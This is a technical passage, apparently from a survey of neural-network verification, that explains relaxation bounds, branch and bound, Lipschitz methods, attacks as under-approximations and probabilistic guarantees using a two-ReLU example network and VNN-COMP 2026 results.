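A score of 4 would need both ReLUs to output 2 at once, but the first does so only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). The intervals don't capture that both units depend on the same x₂, so the method combines the worst case for one unit with an incompatible worst case for the other. In exchange, the method needs only about as much computation as running the network twice.

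### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps some of this information by bounding each unit with a linear expression in the inputs. Stable ReLUs need no approximation, since they output either u or 0 throughout the region. An undecided ReLU has a sum u that ranges from a negative l to a positive h, and its output y satisfies

y ≤ h / (h − l) · (u − l).

The right-hand side is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (l, 0) to (h, h). The graph bends upward, so it never rises above this line. For a lower bound, y ≥ αu holds for any α between 0 and 1.

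To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier then works backwards:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs are left.
4. It sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

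In the example network, l = −2 and h = 2 for both ReLUs, so the upper lines are ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Their sum is x₁ + 2, because the x₂ terms cancel. This is at most 3, so linear relaxation proves s(x) ≤ 3, which is better than 4 but still too loose for T = 2.5.

In a deeper network, the verifier needs l and h for each undecided ReLU before it can draw the lines, so it repeats these steps for each unit, layer by layer.

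The main methods of this type differ in the slope of the lower line. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly, which appeared soon afterwards, allow other slopes. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN that is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

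These slopes don't affect the upper bound on s, which uses only upper lines, but they strongly affect the lower bound. With α = ½ for both ReLUs, the lower bound is s ≥ x₁ ≥ −1. With α = 1 it is s ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, and with α = 0 it is s ≥ 0, which is exact. Yet the area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph, a common measure of tightness, is the same for all three slopes. Wu and colleagues report that researchers have proposed several such measures for single units, but that none reliably gives the tightest bound for a whole network.

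### Where the slack enters

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues trace the slack in these bounds to several causes, which the example network can illustrate.

Every undecided ReLU adds some slack. At the point (1, 0), the upper lines allow each ReLU to output 1.5 instead of 1, as fractional values of z did in the mixed-integer encoding. This slack also makes Relusplitter's rewritten networks harder to verify. Relusplitter replaces u with the equal expression 2 + ReLU(u − 2) − ReLU(2 − u), but linear relaxation with equal slopes only bounds that expression above by u + ½.

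The method also loses information by treating units in the same layer separately. It draws its lines as if the two sums could take any pair of values between −2 and 2, but half of those pairs are impossible because |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is at most 2 on the square. A verifier that handled both ReLUs together could use the bound s ≤ 1 + x₁, which gives the true maximum of 2.

Slack from early layers makes later bounds looser. Suppose we add a unit that computes ReLU(s − 2.5). Its true output is always 0, since s never exceeds 2. But if the verifier has only established that s lies between 0 and 3, it can't determine whether the ReLU is active, and linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the output. Intervals alone would give 1.5.

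These effects build up quickly. Wu and colleagues give the example of a small network with two hidden layers and S-shaped activation functions. The true range of one output is 0.127 to 0.392, while the relaxation gives 0.039 to 0.495, which is 72% wider.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines can reduce the slack only up to a limit. For a single ReLU with a given l and h, the tightest convex set is the triangle formed by y ≥ 0, y ≥ u and the upper line. A verifier can keep all three constraints for every ReLU and solve the resulting linear program exactly. Salman and colleagues prove that no method that relaxes each layer separately can give a tighter bound, including methods that solve the dual problem. In the example network, the linear program also gives 3, so the quick method already achieves the best bound of this kind.

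To see how much slack remains in practice, they solved these linear programs for every unit of several image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They measured the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or would misclassify after some change of at most ε per pixel. The table shows results for three networks of the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, tested on handwritten digits.

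| Training | ε | Ordinary test error | True robust error | Upper bound, best relaxation | Upper bound, fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.1% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.3% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To be verifiable | 0.1 | 4.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The true values come from a mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per query, and it timed out on some images for the first two networks. Even with these timeouts, the best relaxation overstates the robust error of the network trained on attacked images by at least 27 percentage points. Most of the gap therefore comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, and the extra computation reduced it by only about 10 points.

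A barrier of this kind applies only to methods that share its assumptions. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still relaxing one unit at a time, by bounding the ReLU in terms of the separate inputs to its sum instead of the sum alone. In the example network, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives s ≤ 2, which is exact and immediately settles the case T = 2.5.

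Choosing among the valid lines is difficult. For example, 1 + x₁ is also an upper bound on both ReLUs, but using it twice gives s ≤ 2 + 2x₁ ≤ 4, which is no better than the interval bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports that, on a set of standard test networks, its fast algorithm proved more than any method limited by the barrier could. Splitting the query into smaller ones also gets past the barrier, and the leading tools rely on it.

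### Hardness of approximation

The minimum adversarial distortion of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the network break the requirement. A one-sided verifier can bound it from below by proving that no counterexample exists within some distance of the input.

In the example network with T = 1.9, if each coordinate of the point (0, 0) changes by at most r, the highest score is 2r, so the requirement holds up to r = 0.95. Linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 3r on the score and proves the requirement only up to r = 0.63. Intervals give 4r and prove it only up to r = 0.475. The radius proved by linear relaxation is therefore too small by a factor of 1.5, and the radius proved by intervals is too small by a factor of 2.

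Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n on every network with n units when changes are measured by their ℓ₁ size. The ℓ₁ size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates, and the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9, so even a guarantee this loose is impossible for fast algorithms in general. The proof translates set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible, into a robustness query. Computer scientists already knew that set cover is this hard to approximate.

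The theorem doesn't cover the ℓ∞ distance that most robustness queries use, and it concerns the worst case. In practice, the bounds are often tight enough to be informative. On small networks, Weng and colleagues found that their lower bounds were within a factor of two or three of the exact values from Reluplex, and their method was more than 10,000 times faster. Salman and colleagues compared the relaxations' lower bounds with the smallest successful attack they could find, using ten images per dataset. The two differed by a factor of 1.5 to 5 for digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images.

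### Networks trained to be verifiable

An engineer who can retrain the network can tighten the bounds by changing the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Training for verifiability also computes a bound on the worst error within a small region around each example and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound.

Suppose such training turned the example network into 2·ReLU(x₁). Interval propagation would then give the exact maximum, 2, which proves the requirement for T = 2.5. But at the point (0, 1), the new network gives a danger score of 0, where the original gives 1. If the original score was right, the training has made the network easier to verify but less accurate.

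The table above shows a favourable case. Training the digit classifier to be verifiable, rather than on attacked images, raised its ordinary error from 3.3% to 4.1% but reduced the proved upper bound on its robust error from 61.6% to 17.2%. Most of that improvement came from tighter bounds, since the true robust error was at least 16.3% before and 14.5% after.

On harder images the cost is much higher. Konstantin Kaulen's networks for the 2026 competition use a recent training method called MTL-IBP, which combines the error on attacked images with a worst-case error computed from intervals. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the three networks of standard width:

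| Images | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small colour photographs, and a change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale. The network trained to withstand changes of eight steps was 26 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the one trained for two. The full loss is larger, because even the two-step network is somewhat less accurate than a normally trained one, but the competition included no normally trained network for comparison.

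Even with the tighter bounds, simple methods are not sufficient. The proved accuracies in this table come from α,β-CROWN, which splits queries. Salman and colleagues point out that the bounds used during training need not be tight. Interval bounds are among the loosest available, but training with them has produced some of the most verifiable networks, presumably because the network adapts to whichever bound the training uses. A user can verify the trained network with a tighter method.

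### Attacks as under-approximations

Every run of the network provides an under-approximation, since it shows one value that the output certainly takes. Random sampling is a slow way to find bad outputs. An attack instead searches for them by following the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a fixed step in each coordinate and moves back to the edge of the region if it has stepped outside.

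Suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1) in the example network with a step size of 0.5. Both ReLUs are active there, so the score is 2x₁ and the attack increases x₁. The first step moves to (0.7, 0.1). The second reaches (1.2, 0.1), which is outside the square, and is projected back to (1, 0.1) on the edge. The score there is 2, so two steps refute T = 1.999, which a grid of a million tests failed to do.

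If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.1), however, both ReLUs are inactive and the score is 0 throughout the neighbourhood, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. The same happens for starting points in a quarter of the square. The chance that ten random starts all fail is only about one in a million, but for a large network nobody knows what fraction of starts would fail.

Attacks do miss counterexamples in practice. In experiments by Salman and colleagues, PGD gave a lower bound of 11.5% on the robust error of one digit classifier, and the mixed-integer solver raised that bound to 14.4%. A user who took PGD's figure as the true robust error would have missed about a fifth of the failures that the solver found.

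Some under-approximations cover a whole range of outputs instead of listing individual ones. The example network gives 0 at (−1, 0) and 2 at (1, 0), and its output changes continuously between them, so it must produce every value from 0 to 2. This kind of under-approximation is called an inner reachable set. It can prove that at least one input makes a network produce a particular output, such as a command for full braking.

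An inner set is harder to find for several outputs together than for one. Each of the two ReLUs in the example produces every value from 0 to 2, but they never both output 2, so the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] is not an inner set.

Under-approximations can also help tighten bounds. For an S-shaped activation function, a verifier can choose among many valid bounding lines, and the best one depends on which values of u the unit actually receives. Wu and colleagues' tool, *DualApp*, estimates those values by sampling or gradient descent. It then picks a line that is close to the function on the estimated range but remains valid on the wider range the verifier has proved. An error in the estimate can therefore loosen the bound but not invalidate it. On 84 networks, DualApp improved results by up to 71% over other methods.

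### SuperSimple: one attack and one bound

SuperSimple, the baseline that Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition, shows what one-sided methods can settle on their own. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and reports "unknown" if none of them settles the query. On the example network, it would refute T = 1.9 and T = 1.999 but fail to prove T = 2.5, because its upper bound would be 3. The next table compares it with α,β-CROWN, using counts from Ladner and colleagues.

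| Benchmark | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| Distribution shifts | 53 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| NN4Sys | 26 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
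| All 24 regular benchmarks | 544 | 1,982 | 1,007 | 1,182 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The safeNLP benchmark raises the first figure considerably, because the attack found every known counterexample there. On the other benchmarks combined, SuperSimple found 66% as many counterexamples and 24% as many proofs. So, at least on these queries, a plain attack is a much better substitute for a full verifier than a plain bound is.

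The comparison somewhat understates how well the bounds perform. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which most competing verifiers had, and the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed queries that a basic method could prove. On the malware classifiers, where these disadvantages were absent or mattered less, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 queries and came second.

SuperSimple's attack can miss counterexamples, and on SoundnessBench it found none of the hidden ones. The organisers also counted 14 wrong answers against SuperSimple, all on the SAT ReLU benchmark. They count a missing counterexample file as a wrong answer, so these may not be false proofs.

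### SobolBox: a conclusion in the wrong direction

SobolBox reports "unsatisfiable" based on the range of outputs that its search has found. This range is an under-approximation, so it doesn't prove that the result is correct.

The results were nevertheless mostly right. The organisers accepted 204 of these claims in 2026. Of those, 194 concern three benchmarks on which several other tools settled every query without contradicting SobolBox. SobolBox shared first place on two of those benchmarks.

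SobolBox also received two penalties, both on a benchmark of image-generating networks. α,β-CROWN found 12 counterexamples there and SobolBox found 10, so the penalties may well be for two false proofs, although missing files could again be the cause. The penalties subtracted more points than SobolBox earned for its 19 correct answers on the benchmark.

Its success probably depends on the size of the input region. All but one of the 204 claims concern networks with at most five inputs, where a sampler can cover the region fairly densely. On safeNLP, with 30 inputs, SobolBox found only 203 of the 662 counterexamples. The limit of 20 seconds per query may be part of the reason, since SobolBox usually needed more than a minute to return "unsatisfiable" on ACAS Xu. Still, if a search misses more than two-thirds of known counterexamples, its failure to find one is weak evidence that a region has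 none.

### The set of safe inputs

So far the approximations have been sets of outputs. An engineer may instead want to know which inputs are safe, for example to build a monitor that switches the network off when it receives any other input. The set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs is called its preimage. An under-approximation of the safe inputs contains only safe inputs, so it serves as a certificate. An over-approximation, which is the useful kind for outputs, may include unsafe inputs.

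In the example network, linear relaxation gave s ≤ x₁ + 2 on the whole square. With T = 1.9, this upper bound proves that every input with x₁ ≤ −0.1 is safe, which covers 45% of the square. It cannot prove the requirement for the whole square, because some inputs violate it. The region proved safe is an under-approximation of the safe inputs, because the bound over-approximates the outputs.

A lower bound instead gives an over-approximation of the safe set. Since s ≥ 2x₁, every input with x₁ > 0.95 is unsafe, so all the safe inputs have x₁ ≤ 0.95. A monitor that accepted every input with x₁ ≤ 0.95 would accept the unsafe point (0.95, 1), where the score is 1.95. A monitor that accepted only inputs with x₁ ≤ −0.1 would never accept an unsafe one, but it would reject more than half of the square, even though 97% of the square is safe.

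Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang and Marta Kwiatkowska developed a method that computes under-approximations of preimages from linear bounds and enlarges them by splitting the input region. In the example, splitting the square at x₁ = 0 and relaxing each half separately would raise the certified share from 45% to 71%. Sampling could show that the true share is close to 97%, but it establishes safety only for the sampled inputs, and the monitor has to classify unsampled ones.

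## Anytime guarantees: bounds that converge

An anytime verifier tightens a lower bound L and an upper bound U on a quantity, such as the maximum of s, until the user stops it. The user then has bounds on both sides, rather than a timeout with no result or a loose one-sided bound.

### The two sequences of bounds

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, give a formal definition. Let R be the true value. The lower bounds form a sequence l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … that never exceeds R, and the upper bounds form a sequence u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … that never falls below R. A sequence is strict if every new bound improves on the last one until it equals R. If the user interrupts the tool at step t, it returns two numbers:

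centre = (lₜ + uₜ) / 2, radius = (uₜ − lₜ) / 2.

The true value differs from the centre by at most the radius. With L = 2 and U = 3, for example, the tool would report 2.5 ± 0.5. Unlike in a measurement with an error bar, the centre is no better a guess than the ends. In the example network, the true maximum is 2, the bottom of that range.

The developer of such a tool has to prove that each bound is valid at every step, because the user may stop at any of them, and that the gap uₜ − lₜ tends to zero. Strict improvement alone doesn't ensure that the gap closes. For example, the upper bounds 2.2, 2.11, 2.101 and so on improve forever without getting below 2.1. Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem because they count changed pixels, and a whole number can rise only finitely many times before it reaches its limit.

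### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers get converging bounds from branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published in 1960 as a method for optimisation problems with discrete variables. For the requirement s(x) ≤ T it works as follows:

1. Start a list that contains only the whole input region.
2. Take a part from the list, compute an upper bound on s there, and run the network at one or more of its points.
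3. If a run gives an output above T, stop and return that input as a counterexample.
4. If the upper bound is at most T, discard the part. Otherwise split it in two and put both pieces on the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty, which proves the requirement.

Throughout the run, U is the largest upper bound over all the parts and L is the largest output seen so far. Splitting tightens U because each unit's sum has a narrower range on a smaller region, so the lines of a linear relaxation lie closer to the ReLU's graph.

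Suppose the verifier halves the square across x₁, and then keeps halving the strip nearest x₁ = 1. On a strip of width w, both sums lie between −w and 2. The two upper lines add up to 4(x₁ + w)/(2 + w), which is largest at x₁ = 1, and so

U = 4(1 + w)/(2 + w).

The strips further left all have upper bounds below 2, so they don't affect U. A run at (1, 0) gives L = 2.

| Width w | U | L | Centre ± radius |
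|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (whole square) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 ± 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 | 2.33 ± 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.2 ± 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.22 | 2 | 2.11 ± 0.11 |

The verifier proves the requirement for T = 2.5 at w = 0.5. By then it has computed bounds for five regions: the square, its two halves, and the two halves of the right half. The gap roughly halves with each further split and drops below 0.001 after eleven.

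The lower bound is exact from the start only because the verifier happened to run the network at (1, 0). If it had tried only the centre of each strip, L would have been 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and refuting T = 1.999 would have taken eleven halvings. An attack finds the counterexample much sooner, as the previous section showed.

The choice of split also matters. Halving the square across x₂ instead of x₁ also gives U = 2.67, but in both halves, so the verifier can discard neither for T = 2.5. Boetius and colleagues choose splits with a heuristic that computes quick interval bounds for each candidate and picks the one that seems to help most.

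In the example only one strip stays open at a time, but harder queries leave many parts open, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the result as a search tree that grows exponentially. Halving the range of every input once creates 32 parts for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about 10²³⁶ for an image of 784 pixels. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on the phases of ReLUs instead. The resulting trees can be small. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tree sizes of 163 for a network with 512 ReLUs and 2,535 for one with 1,024, so most phases never need fixing.

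### Requirements that hold with no margin

The requirement s(x) ≤ 2 is true, but U exceeds 2 at every width, so halving the strip never proves it. Halving x₂ as well doesn't help, since any box at the corner (1, 1) still has an upper bound slightly above 2. Splitting by phase proves the requirement, because it gives the exact maximum in each of the four cases, and none is above 2.

Converging bounds therefore give a Boolean answer whenever T differs from the true maximum. Once the gap is smaller than that difference, either U is at most T or L is above T. In the example, this takes two halvings for T = 2.5, eight for T = 2.01 and eleven for T = 2.001. If T equals the maximum, the verifier can prove the requirement only if U reaches the maximum after finitely many steps. Phase splitting with exact bounds ensures this for ReLU networks, because they have finitely many combinations of phases.

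Repeated halving with interval bounds cannot settle s(x) ≤ 2 in finite time. Boetius and colleagues call the method complete, but their definition requires a complete verifier to settle every query in finite time. They exclude such cases when they prove their own algorithm complete, and they call the exclusion mild because a user can tighten the requirement by a tiny amount. On the example network, tightening T from 2 to 1.999 produces a counterexample with s = 2, which still satisfies the original requirement. A user who wants a proof can instead loosen T to 2.001, if the application allows it.

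When phase splitting fixes a ReLU as active, the ReLU's input must be non-negative, but plain linear relaxation can't use that condition. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, explains that the split may therefore fail to tighten the bounds. β-CROWN, which gives α,β-CROWN its β, adds the missing condition with an adjustable multiplier.

When both ReLUs are active, for example, s = 2x₁. This expression can be as low as −2 on the whole square, but it is never below 0 where both ReLUs are active. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are nonnegative in this phase, so subtracting β ≥ 0 times each of them from s never raises it. With β = 1 for both, the result is 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0, so the lower bound rises from −2 to 0, which is exact. Any such β gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a looser one. The tool can search for good values on a graphics processor,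 for many subproblems at once.

### Lipschitz optimisation

An earlier group of methods obtained converging bounds without using the network's weights. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. The first section used this property with K = 2 to turn a million test runs into a proof. Most common layer types are Lipschitz continuous.

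DeepGO, from *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) by Wenjie Ruan, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska, applies the idea adaptively. Suppose only x₁ varies and x₂ = 0. Runs at the two ends give s(−1, 0) = 0 and s(1, 0) = 2. With K = 2, s cannot exceed either of two lines that rise inward from these points with slope 2. The lines cross at x₁ = 0.5 at a height of 3, so U = 3. DeepGO runs the network at the crossing, gets s = 1, and draws new lines from there. The highest crossing is now at 2, so U = L after three runs. With K = 4, which is valid but loose, the first upper bound would have been 5 and the second 2.75.

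With several inputs, DeepGO nests the search, solving the problem over the remaining inputs for each value of the first input it tries. At ten runs per input, ten inputs need ten billion runs. The 2018 paper argues that performance doesn't depend on the size of the network. This is fair for the number of runs at a given K, but each run takes longer on a larger network, and K may grow with depth. Huang and colleagues conclude that DeepGO can handle state-of-the-art networks, but only when few inputs vary.

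The method also needs a valid K. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates K as the steepest slope between earlier runs, multiplied by a factor above 1. In the example, the first two runs give a slope of 1. With a factor of 1.1, the tool would use s(1, 0) = 2 to compute a lower bound of 0.9 for s(0, 0), whose true value is 0. The estimate is meant to exceed the true constant eventually, but a user who stops before then may get an invalid bound, so such bounds lack the main property of an anytime guarantee.

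DeepGame bounds the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from an input to the nearest counterexample. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) replaces the continuous input space with a grid and treats the search as a game. One player picks a feature, meaning a group of pixels, and the other changes pixels within it. Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its trials on moves that have worked well so far, looks for counterexamples, and the distance to each one is an upper bound on the radius. For an image of a German traffic sign, a change of Euclidean size 0.88 switched the network's classification from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight", so the safe radius for that image is at most 0.88.

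The lower bounds come from A\*, a search method that always extends the change with the smallest estimated total size. The estimate is never too high, so when A\* reaches a given size, it has ruled out every smaller change on the grid. The result covers inputs between grid points only if the grid is fine enough for the network's true Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues consider a tight constant hard to estimate, so they assume that some constant exists and work with a chosen grid spacing.

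DeepTRE, the tool of Ruan and colleagues, measures distance as the number of changed pixels (the L₀ distance). At step t, it examines every set of t pixels and searches a grid of values for the change that most reduces the network's confidence in the original label. If the worst change leaves the label intact, the lower bound rises to t. For the upper bound, the tool combines the most damaging changes until the label flips, then counts the changed pixels.

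A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples. With ten brightness values per pixel, the third step, which covers the triples, takes about 80 billion runs for one image. Ruan and colleagues tested the tool on 15 networks, including five ImageNet classifiers, but concede that full convergence may be impractical for large networks.

The lower bound has a further weakness, at least as the check is described. The check tests only the change that most reduces the original label's confidence, so it can miss a different change that flips the label. Suppose the tested change lowers the confidence to 0.40 and leaves two rival labels at 0.30 each, so the original label survives. Another change might lower the confidence only to 0.45 but raise one rival to 0.55, which flips the label. This can't happen with only two labels.

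Branch and bound with linear relaxation has largely replaced these methods. Boetius and colleagues name α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou, all based on branch and bound, as leaders of recent competitions. One likely reason is that Lipschitz methods use a single K, set by the steepest part of the network, everywhere. On the box −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ −0.5, −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5, both ReLUs are inactive, and linear relaxation gives the exact upper bound, 0. A Lipschitz bound with K = 2, computed from a run at the box's centre, gives 1. DeepGO's approach still has the advantage of working when the user can run a network but can't see its weights.

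### Faster searches in 2025 and 2026

Suppose a subproblem needs six more phase splits before its upper bound falls below T. An ordinary search computes bounds after every split, although the first five results show only that more splitting is needed. Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, tries to skip such intermediate computations. It tracks the margin, T minus the upper bound. If the margin is −3 for the whole region and −2 after two splits, BMiner extrapolates that it will reach zero after six splits. It then fixes six ReLUs at once and computes bounds for the resulting subproblem. If the proof succeeds, BMiner checks whether fewer splits would have been enough and queues the alternatives it skipped.

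This works well only if the margin usually improves with each split. α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes after every split and sometimes gets a worse bound than before. On four of the five networks that Ren and colleagues tested, the margin never got worse along 97–99% of the paths through the search tree, but on the fifth this was true of only 72%. A tool can keep the earlier bound when the new one is worse, since a bound for a region also holds for every part of it.

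On 500 queries about digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, BMiner's average running time was 17–29% lower than α,β-CROWN's, depending on the network. The largest saving was 44.7%, and in the worst case BMiner took 16.7% longer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, BMiner settled 385 queries and α,β-CROWN settled 371. Saving about a fifth of the time therefore settled only 14 more queries, less than 3% of the total, as one would expect if difficulty grows exponentially.

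A third tool in the comparison, Oliva, proved only 284 requirements but found 44 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 7. Oliva therefore found counterexamples for at least 37 queries that α,β-CROWN left open. Perhaps α,β-CROWN was run without the attack that verifiers usually try first.

Other methods shrink each subproblem. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites several, including *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), by Duo Zhou and colleagues, which clips the input region with linear constraints. In the example network, linear relaxation gives s ≤ x₁ + 2 on the whole square, so any counterexample to s(x) ≤ 2.5 must have x₁ > 0.5. The verifier can clip away the rest of the square. The upper bound on the remaining strip is 2.4, which completes the proof after two bound computations instead of five.

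### Proved bounds on a violation probability

Branch and bound can also bound a probability. PV, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, splits the input region into boxes and tries to prove each box safe, meaning all its inputs meet the requirement, or unsafe, meaning all of them violate it. The total probability of the boxes proved unsafe is a lower bound on the violation probability. One minus the total probability of the boxes proved safe is an upper bound. PV then splits the most probable undecided boxes and repeats.

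For the example network with T = 1.9 and inputs spread uniformly over the square, linear relaxation with strips of width 0.5 proves three of the four strips safe, so the violation probability is at most 25%. With strips of width 1/8, it is at most 12.5%. At width 1/32, the verifier can also prove the rightmost strip unsafe, and the probability is between 1.6% and 7.8%.

If the verifier only splits x₁, however, these bounds converge to 2.5% and 5%, while the true value is 2.56%. For x₁ between 0.9 and 0.95, whether an input is safe depends on x₂, so splitting x₁ alone can't separate the safe inputs from the unsafe ones. This is why the convergence proof for PV requires the tool to keep splitting every input dimension. The proof also requires that the tool eventually reaches every box with positive probability, that the gap between a box's bounds closes as the box shrinks, and that inputs exactly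 on the boundary have probability zero. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues used a splitting heuristic that doesn't meet the first condition, because it was the fastest. They report that a variant that meets it performs about as well.

For three of the ACAS Xu networks and one of the standard properties, PV gave these bounds on the violation probability, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor:

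| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact values come from another tool, ProVe_SLR, which took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network on different hardware. For N₄,₉, the centre of the bounds after ten seconds is about 1.7%, eleven times the true value, so a user should rely on the two bounds rather than their centre. The bounds also answer the Boolean query, because a lower bound above zero proves that the property fails. PV showed this within ten seconds for two of the three networks.

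The sampling tool ε-ProVe gives an upper bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. PV's bound is certain, and in 13 of 36 cases it was also tighter and took less time to compute. In the other 23, a user has to decide whether certainty is worth a longer wait or a looser bound.

PV can also compare probabilities. To check a fairness requirement, it bounds the rate of favourable decisions in each group. Suppose the rate for disadvantaged applicants must be at least 0.8 times the rate for advantaged ones. If PV bounds the two rates to 0.40–0.44 and 0.50–0.54, their ratio is between 0.74 and 0.88, so the requirement may or may not hold. If PV narrows the bounds to 0.42–0.43 and 0.51–0.52, the ratio is at least 0.807 and the requirement holds.

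On a set of fairness queries about very small networks, PV took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare, an earlier sound tool. PV also solved four more queries than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On 125 robustness queries about an ACAS Xu network, PV averaged 21 seconds, compared with a reported 33 minutes for SpaceScanner on better hardware.

All these networks have few inputs, and the number of inputs seems to be the main limit on PV. Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data in which a network with ten hidden units predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. PV finished in under 30 minutes with seven input variables but took more than an hour with eight. In a version with four inputs, increasing the number of hidden units to as many as 10,000 hardly affected the time, though the researchers caution that the larger networks may not have learned anything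 more complicated.

PV can't easily use the phase splitting that works for images, because phase splits cut the input region into irregular pieces whose probabilities are hard to compute. The probability of a box is easy to compute for many distributions. As with sampling, the bounds apply only to inputs from the distribution that the user supplies.

### What an interrupted run is worth

Suppose a verifier working on s(x) ≤ 2.5 stops after one halving, with L = 2 and U = 2.67. It hasn't settled the query, but it can report more than "timeout", because it has proved that the danger score never exceeds 2.67. If the limit of 2.5 included a safety allowance and real harm begins at 3, that bound may be all an assessor needs. The run also refutes every limit below 2.

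U is set by the open part of the region with the largest upper bound. Splitting other parts doesn't lower U, so a tool designed to be interrupted should usually split that part first. The gap also doesn't show how much longer the query will take, because later splits may narrow it much less than earlier ones.

Many current tools compute these bounds but don't report them. α,β-CROWN, for example, computes a bound for every subproblem it examines, and Ren and colleagues were able to record them. Developers have little reason to report such partial results because the usual query format has the limit T built in and covers only whether a counterexample exists, and VNN-COMP gives no points for them.

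For image classifiers, a partial bound would often be of little use. For example, a proof that the correct label's score is never more than 0.3 below a rival's doesn't show whether the label ever changes. A more useful result would be the largest change per pixel for which the tool can prove robustness, along with the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Partial bounds are most useful when the output is a meaningful quantity, such as a braking distance or a probability.

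An interrupted run can be informative even if the query would never finish. For T = 2, after ten halvings of the example square, the only undecided part is a strip covering 0.1% of it, and U is 2.002. The verifier has proved that at most one input in a thousand breaks the requirement under a uniform distribution, and that no input exceeds the limit by more than 0.002, but it hasn't proved the requirement itself. Only the second bound protects against an adversary who can choose inputs inside the strip.

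## Statistical guarantees: claims from random samples

A verifier that halves the example square ten times can prove that at most one input in a thousand gives a score above 2. A tester can support a similar claim for any limit T by running the network on 2,995 random inputs and finding no score above T. The tester doesn't need to know the weights, and the network can be any size, but the claim comes with a confidence level instead of a proof.

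### What the confidence refers to

A statistical guarantee has the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the violation probability under distribution D is at most ε." A given network's violation probability p is fixed and only the sample is random, so the confidence describes the procedure (see the first section). Whatever p is, the procedure issues a false claim with probability at most δ.

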